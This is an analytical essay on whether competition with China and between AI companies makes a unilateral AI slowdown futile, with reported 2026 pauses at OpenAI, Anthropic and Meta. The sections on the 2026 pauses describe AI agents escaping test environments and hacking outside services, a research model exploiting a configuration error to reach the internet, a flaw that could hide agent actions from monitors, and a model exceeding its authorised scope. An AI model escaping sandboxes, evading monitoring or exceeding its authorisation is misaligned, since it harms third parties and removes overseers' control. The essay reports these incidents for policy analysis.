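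Whether halting is worthwhile for a selfish government depends heavily on how likely its rival is to continue. Suppose the government considers a catastrophe 99 times as bad as the prize is good, both systems carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and it is sure to finish first if it continues. If the rival has a 90 per cent chance of continuing, halting is worthwhile only if coming second to a rival whose system causes no catastrophe would be less than about a ninth as bad as the prize is good. If that chance is 30 per cent, halting is worthwhile even if coming second would be 22 times as bad as the prize is good.

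With more rivals, it is more likely that at least one will go ahead after a country halts. If two other countries each have a 30 per cent chance of going ahead, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 51 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent whoever builds the system, a halt then lowers it by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 7 if there were only one rival.

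Delay has some value even if replacement is nearly certain. Suppose the rival needs another year, and safety research in that time lowers the risk from its system from 10 to 9 per cent. A halt then removes 1.9 percentage points of risk instead of 1. The year might also allow negotiation.

The formula underestimates the benefit of a halt if the first system does not shut out the others. Suppose the rival has a 90 per cent chance of building its system whatever the leader does, and each system has an independent 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 18.1 per cent if the leader continues and 9 per cent if it halts, so halting lowers it by 9.1 percentage points. The argument that "they will build it anyway" is therefore much stronger if only the winner's system matters.

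### How far China is behind

China is the United States' most important rival. In late 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, published an analysis of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed down. By its estimate, Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind the best American models, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely.

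The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. For the second, ChinaTalk relies on the Institute for Progress. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, the institute estimated that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. It also estimated that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Adding those 6.5 months to the observed seven gives the second figure.

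The institute calculates a gap of 6.5 months by subtraction, close to what Epoch AI observed. This is encouraging, but the two figures could match by luck, since smuggled chips, for instance, narrow the gap while better American access to talent may widen it.

The 13-to-14-month estimate is much less certain than the observed gap. ChinaTalk describes the evidence on distillation as useful but scarce, with experiments on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 among the few sources. Its author also suspects that the true American lead is two months longer, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese companies release theirs quickly. Adding those two months would raise the observed gap to about nine months and the other estimate to 15 to 16.

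Coming second has advantages besides distillation. ChinaTalk compares it to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A follower can copy methods that have already worked, hear about others from researchers who change jobs, and buy training material after its price has fallen. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* also attributes much of the gap to the time followers need to get such material and train on it. If so, a lab can be months behind without being worse at research.

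Researchers and companies have quickly imitated AI advances before. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. After OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies followed with similar models.

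Other estimates of the gap are similar or slightly shorter. In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future put it at three to six months in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap*. Moonshot says Kimi K3 performs about as well as the best American models, but CFR reports that a joint American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in hacking ability.

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a 2.7 per cent gap in test scores from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. This gap does not show how long the follower will need to catch up, because the last few points on a test may take months to gain. It also leaves out unreleased models.

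### What would happen if the United States slowed down

ChinaTalk considers two ways to slow American AI. In the first, the government limits what companies may use, such as computing power or AI systems that automate AI research. In the second, companies keep building but test each new model for longer before releasing it.

Under the first plan, ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead, though probably not all. Each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the step before, so a country that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress.

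The Institute for Progress's figures can be used to estimate the loss. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table assumes that every doubling is worth the same, that distillation still recovers half the lead, and that Chinese computing power follows its current trend.

| American computing power kept | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
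|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.75 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |

A complete halt is different, since American developers would lose their lead if they stopped for good. Chinese companies could still learn from the models already released and might match them in about seven months, after which they would have no American example to follow.

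The second plan might leave the gap between released models almost unchanged. If American companies hold each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies also wait six months longer for something to copy. According to ChinaTalk, the gap between the best models on each side, released or not, would probably remain and might widen. But this plan does not slow the growth of AI's abilities, as the ChinaTalk author says. It could prevent harm from the public use of a dangerous model, but it would do little about a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

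Both forecasts depend on how much Chinese companies still copy American models. Anthropic says new defences have cut the data that others extract from its models by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. If these defences last, the American lead should grow, giving the United States more room to slow down. But Chinese companies that could no longer copy American models would also lose less if the United States stopped producing new ones.

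The defences may not last. ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Anthropic's Claude models and sometimes sells customers' conversations too. When a model writes software, its actions remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and a Chinese company can test whether the code works. China seems closest to the American frontier in coding, which is also the most useful skill for building better AI.

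Some people object that Chinese companies make up for scarce chips with ingenuity. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments, and that good ideas from China spread to American companies too. *America First* gives Chinese researchers more credit, noting that American laboratories have adopted several of their techniques, but it argues that keeping up with a leader doesn't prove they could take its place. The essay admits that its evidence that they depend on the leader is mostly "a few interesting tweets".

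ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI without first reaching an agreement with China. This is a good answer to the fear that a limited slowdown would put the United States in second place. But if China eventually builds the same dangerous system, a slowdown that preserves the American lead postpones the catastrophe and may not prevent it.

### Chips and models that anyone can download

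Limits on chip sales can slow a rival trying to replace what another country stops building. According to TechRadar, Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. He also says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they may buy under licence, because they want to develop their own.

American officials disagree about how tightly to restrict chip sales to China. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent takes a harder line. Trump wants to sell only older chips and would accept selling none, but he pointed out that China will make its own if it cannot buy them. That possibility matters more the longer a halt lasts, because a chip shortage that holds China back for a year may have ended after ten.

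Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race. Models of racing give this some support, since a leader with a large lead can take more precautions without falling behind. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

Kimi K3 and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. JPMorgan, which Qi quotes, judged them close to the best American models. If the United States halted, any developer with enough computing power, in any country, could continue from such models. Even if the American government trusted Beijing, it would have to consider the chance that someone else would go ahead.

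### What officials have argued since September 2026

In September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. He thought AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent wanted to hold the laboratories accountable for what they create, but insisted on staying ahead of China. Qi cites Reuters for both men's remarks.

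Their argument is stronger against a permanent halt than against a limited slowdown, because the United States could still be ahead after a slowdown if ChinaTalk is right. It also leaves out how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent needs a better reason to continue than keeping a lead.

Trump has become a little more open to guardrails. In September he was reluctant to add them because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he told reporters that superintelligence "may be too super" and that the two of them would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details, according to KJZZ.

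If Trump's main objection is to rules that restrain only the United States, this is consistent with his promise at the Shenzhen summit to block global regulation, because joint rules would restrain China too. But a remark at a press conference is weak evidence of a change in policy, especially as he also said he would keep promoting new data centres.

VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than themselves.

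Several commentators in China read the American proposals as an attempt to contain the country. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Global Times that American companies became nervous as Chinese models improved. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, thought Americans expected other countries to treat them as they would treat others. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, criticised "fear-mongering" and called for open and inclusive development.

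Amodei gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion by combining his appeal with demands for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Together, these can look like a plan to stop China from catching up. But a leader who sincerely feared losing control of AI might ask for the same things, since a larger lead would make it safer to slow down. Chip controls can therefore make it easier for one country to slow down alone, while making an agreement between the two harder to reach.

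Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work. He may still be right that neither would accept a long halt alone.

### The US–China dialogue on AI

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026, the two governments discussed AI in their trade negotiations for the first time, in New York. According to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, had led the discussion. Trump and Xi met in Washington the next day and agreed to hold the dialogue regularly and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

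The two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words, both promising to "exchange views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither statement mentions a limit on development. The next meeting was to take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) also reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

In a commentary reproduced in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese state media account Yuyuan Tantian suggested that China and the United States could use their November meeting to agree on what counts as a serious risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring other countries into the discussion. It also called for consequences for a government that failed to report. Such consequences would make the channel more useful, because the government with the most embarrassing incident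 has the strongest reason to hide it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that to set up such a channel, both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought one likely reason for a notification would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into computers in the other country.

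*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes a similar example by the researcher Christopher LaRoche, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If an American AI agent accidentally got into important Chinese systems, Washington would need a way to convince Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack. A hotline could help prevent a war that neither side wanted, even if both continued to race.

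Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance with the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, according to TechRadar. The separate AI dialogue had not yet taken place when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 21 November, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the dialogue's date as 27 November. On 24 November, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place.

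Even a successful meeting would have had modest aims. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He thought Trump was willing to talk partly because Trump was confident of being ahead. VOA reports that McGuire sees an obstacle on China's side, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The talks could still affect replacement indirectly if they gave each government a better idea of how seriously the other takes the danger.

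### Regulatory races to the bottom and to the top

If competition made restraint impossible, we would also expect governments to avoid smaller restrictions that might drive companies away. Economists and lawyers have studied this possibility in other industries for decades. They call it a race to the bottom, in which each government loosens its rules to attract business and all of them end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

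Countries have undercut each other's taxes on company profits, for example. The average rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32 per cent in 2000 to under 24 per cent two decades later. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent for large multinationals. This shows that rivals can agree to stop undercutting each other, but the agreement weakened in 2025, when the G7 countries accepted that American companies should be exempt from important parts of it.

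American company law is a more disputed example. Most large American companies register in Delaware, which earns a good share of its revenue from their fees. In *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974), William Cary accused the state of leading a race to the bottom by favouring managers over shareholders. Robert Daines replied in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) that investors valued Delaware companies more highly than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian later found that this advantage had disappeared by the late 1990s. Competition clearly shaped the law, but it is much less certain that shareholders suffered.

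Environmental rules do move some business. Michael Greenstone's *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002) compared American counties under strict air pollution rules with counties under looser ones. Over 15 years, the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the others. Some of these jobs probably moved to the looser counties, so the national loss was smaller.

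But governments do not always respond by loosening their rules. David Konisky's *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (2007) found that American states follow their competitors in tightening enforcement as well as in loosening it.

Strict rules can start a race to the top if companies have to obey them to reach valuable customers. Congress allowed California to set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers would not abandon such a large market, so they built cleaner cars, and other states adopted the same limits. David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Anu Bradford described a similar "Brussels effect", in which companies apply European Union rules on matters such as privacy worldwide because separate versions would cost more.

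A higher authority can reverse such a race. In 2025, Congress and Trump revoked the permission California needed to phase out new petrol cars.

The effect of a national rule depends heavily on whether it covers training AI or selling it. A company can avoid a training ban by training abroad, but a rule on AI products applies wherever the company's laboratory is, as long as it sells to customers in that country. Product rules are therefore easier to maintain under competition, but they may come too late if a system escapes during development. They also don't stop a foreign government from building AI for its own use.

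### What AI laws show about competition

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, would have imposed duties on many high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. An amending law has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Competition probably contributed to the delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, who had written a report for the European Commission on Europe's weak competitiveness, also wanted the high-risk stage delayed. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, which gave the Commission a practical reason to delay as well. The public record does not show which reason mattered more.

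The EU still regulates AI. The same amending law banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had separate duties, including risk assessments for the most capable models. But banning abusive images costs the industry little, so a government worried about competitiveness could easily do it while easing other rules.

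American states have passed AI laws despite strong pressure not to. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, but he mainly objected that the bill regulated models based on their size instead of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Newsom said the law would protect the public while letting the industry thrive.

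New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it days after Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, partly on the ground that a patchwork of rules would hinder the United States in the AI race. She presented it as building on California's law while the federal government lagged behind. But her changes made the act milder, cutting the maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million.

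Illinois has restricted particular uses of AI, with a 2024 law against discrimination by AI in hiring and a 2025 law that bans AI from acting as a therapist. State officials said the second law would protect patients from unqualified products and protect the jobs of human therapists. Competition with other states did not stop the therapy law, and one group of voters, therapists, had an economic interest in passing it.

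These cases are evidence against the claim that competition prevents all regulation. California and New York passed laws without waiting for other states or for China. California did not copy another law, while New York brought its law closer to one that companies already had to obey, which reduced the extra cost.

The cases are much weaker evidence that a country would halt alone. Publishing a safety plan is a small burden for a large AI company compared with abandoning its most advanced model. California could also expect to keep its companies, because their staff, investors and customers were already there. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required more, although we cannot tell how much the fear of losing business influenced him.

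## How AI companies have acted under competition

### The banks before 2008

A bank's failure ruins its shareholders and often costs its managers a fortune, so by the self-interest argument banks should avoid risks that could destroy them. Alan Greenspan, who ran the US Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, relied on this reasoning. In October 2008, a month after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, he told a congressional committee that he had trusted lenders' self-interest to protect their shareholders and was now in "a state of shocked disbelief".

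Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, had already described how competition could override that self-interest. In July 2007 the Financial Times asked him about the cheap loans his bank was making for company takeovers. He said he expected trouble when credit dried up, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". A bank that stopped lending would have lost clients to its rivals at once, without knowing when the losses it was avoiding would have come. Prince resigned that November over the bank's mortgage losses. A year later the government rescued Citigroup with $45 billion and a guarantee covering about $300 billion of its assets.

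Competition is not the only explanation. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011), Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that bank CEOs did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis and lost heavily, which suggests that most of them misjudged the risk. Some also had less to lose than it seemed. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008, before their banks failed.

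Bankers could also leave part of the losses to others. Governments rescued many large banks, and limited liability meant that shareholders could lose no more than they had invested. If a bank borrowed $97 of every $100 it held, its shareholders had only $3 to lose, however large the losses became. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill an AI company's owners too, so they have more reason to be careful than the bankers had. In a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack by a runaway system, they would have the same protection as a bank's shareholders.

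A careful bank could profit from surviving the 2008 financial crisis. JPMorgan Chase had avoided some of its rivals' worst mortgage bets, and that year it bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual cheaply. An AI company that holds back can't profit in this way if a rival's system kills everyone.

### Competition in the companies' own safety rules

Two leading AI companies have explicitly allowed for competition in their safety policies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic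 would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

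According to the competition argument, a company that paused alone would do little for safety and would lose its position. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. That policy resembles the behavior of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who takes only as much care as the lead allows.

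One could defend Anthropic's move from an unconditional to a conditional commitment as more honest, since a company that would never have stopped alone should not promise to. But people had relied on the old promise. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change "massive" and says Anthropic could have written the condition into the policy from the start.

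Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a policy for what it would do if a rival released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that in that case "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, and it would have to announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective".

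How much the condition about overall risk restrains OpenAI depends on how the risks from different systems combine. In Polborn's model, only the least careful player affects the total risk, so OpenAI could always meet the condition by staying slightly more careful than that player, since it would then add no risk. If systems can fail independently, that would not be enough, because each new system adds risk. For example, if two systems each have a 10 per cent risk, adding the second raises the total from 10 to 19 per cent.

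OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is also weaker than it looks, because the risk it allows depends on the risk the rival accepts. If the rival went from accepting a 10 per cent risk to accepting 15, OpenAI could go from 9 per cent to 14 and still keep its promise. However, the clause applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic's reasoning already applies when rivals continue development.

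### The pauses and delays of 2026

If competition made restraint impossible, no company would have stopped work in 2026 while its rivals continued. Several did, though not for long.

| Company | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Rivals' releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents hacked other companies, and its next model seemed dangerously good at hacking | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 |
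| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into three organisations | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Muse Glimmer, Grok 4.6 |
| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
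| OpenAI, October | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The model's planned public release | Shelved | Several Gemini 4 models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | The start of training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for the training | Gemini 4 Neon |

OpenAI's August pause followed the most serious incident of the year. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale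 of hacking ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release, but continued smaller training runs.

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave competition as a reason to speed up the safety work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), he wanted to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, six days after its largest run resumed.

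Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August, the day before it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI had to stop again after one of its research models exploited a configuration error on the 20th to get limited access to the internet. The company paused the training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found flaws that let them escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

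OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival willing to pause only as long as OpenAI did would have kept pausing for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, such slow detection makes mutual restraint harder. METR and Redwood Research, which test AI for dangers, had separately found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the affected production safeguards, but the testers had not verified the fixes.

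OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release after internal tests. OpenAI could have made this decision without fearing extinction, because customers do not want an agent that goes beyond what they have authorised. Safety and commercial interest favoured the same choice in this case.

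According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that his company's delay showed the industry did not need a joint slowdown. That would follow if companies always noticed the danger in time and bore enough of the loss themselves, but the July attack shows that OpenAI, at least, did not notice in time.

Anthropic's latest delay is different because no incident forced it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January 2027 to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and has paused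 the general release of new frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more, while small-scale research continues.

Rivals did not wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half the lead, and OpenAI's 11 days would be about an eighth. We would expect pauses of this length both from a company that gives up part of its lead for safety and from one that has found a fault and needs a few weeks to repair it.

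### What the public commitments require

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to catch up, and he gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by a group of misaligned agents. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned group could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

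Amodei proposes that Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to only the first of these steps. He notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so companies may need a government's permission to slow down together.

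Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would not help if a developer lost control of a system internally.

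The evaluators may also see less than the companies promised. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. According to Mynavi News's summary, they would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it. They would also have to undergo outside tests and admit evaluators. Officials could block a model's training or use if its safeguards did not match its abilities. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

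Congress has passed no such law. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, with exemptions for safety and security research. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months under the proposed law.

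Anthropic can also end the experiment at any time. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and that nobody outside the company saw the original date for its delayed training run. But Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. A false statement there could lead to legal penalties, so the delay is probably real.

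In July, AI company employees petitioned the US government to back an international framework. The petition is not binding, and the signatories did not promise to stop work if the government refused. It is still useful evidence of what they believe, because many of them own shares or options that could lose value in a slowdown.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under its four layers of checks, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an independent auditor and put a committee of its board in charge. The signatories will also meet to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the statement that it "may make sense to codify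 these steps" in law later.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). It also doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI.

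### Why the companies held back

Observers disagree about the companies' motives, and each motive would lead a company to behave somewhat differently. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that readings of Amodei's first essay range from seeing it as a marketing ploy to seeing it as a warning that does not go nearly far enough.

| Main motive | What we should expect to see |
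|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | Delays to training and internal use without an incident to force them, which continue even if a rival pulls ahead |
| Fear of lawsuits and regulation | Pauses after outsiders come to harm, and lobbying for legal protection |
| A better image for selling shares | Cheap, well-publicised gestures before a share sale, and fewer afterwards |
| A wish to slow followers | Support for limits while ahead but not while behind, especially limits that smaller rivals find hard to meet |

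Fear of lawsuits and regulation would explain OpenAI's pauses well. Its agents had broken into other companies' computers, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic also warned investors that people might sue it over harm its models caused, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But a company worried mainly about liability would want a law that protected it from claims. Amodei argues that complying with AI rules should not shield a company from liability, and that states should be free to pass stricter rules than Congress. He risks little by saying so while no bill is close to passing, and Anthropic's lobbying on an actual bill would be better evidence.

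Anthropic's share offering makes its public statements harder to trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. In the S-1, the company listed the training delay among the risks and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Eleven days after trading began, Amodei publicly presented the same delay as an example for others to follow.

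The timing partly counts against this explanation, because an announcement made after the sale could not have raised the price investors paid. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have thought that caution would attract investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, finds that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The filing also says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. (This is compatible, though in tension, with Amodei's public objection, which is to *full* recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement.) Anthropic's shares rose 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the November essay, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so we cannot tell whether investors liked the delay.

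A leading company might also want to slow its competitors. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead, and large companies can afford more lawyers and auditors than small ones. In a reply reported by Freedom Bunker, one critic, AI video start-up co-founder Brivael Le Pogam, accused the established companies of writing rules that would keep others out.

This explanation fits Amodei's proposed law better than Anthropic's own actions, because the November delay and the 14-day wait slow only Anthropic. A mandatory wait would also hurt Anthropic more than a company that relies less on AI for research, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic was not clearly ahead when it made these proposals, and thezvi thinks it struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. But a company that feared being overtaken might also welcome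 a slowdown, so Anthropic's competitive position does not show its motive.

The parts of the November delay that concern alignment are the strongest evidence of fear of catastrophe, because no incident forced them and they affect training as well as release. Better protection against theft is weaker evidence, because the model weights are among the company's most valuable property, which any owner would guard. Amodei also says that Anthropic held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June and probably lost much of its several-month lead. If he is right, the company gave up a large advantage for the sake of caution, but he is the only source for that estimate.

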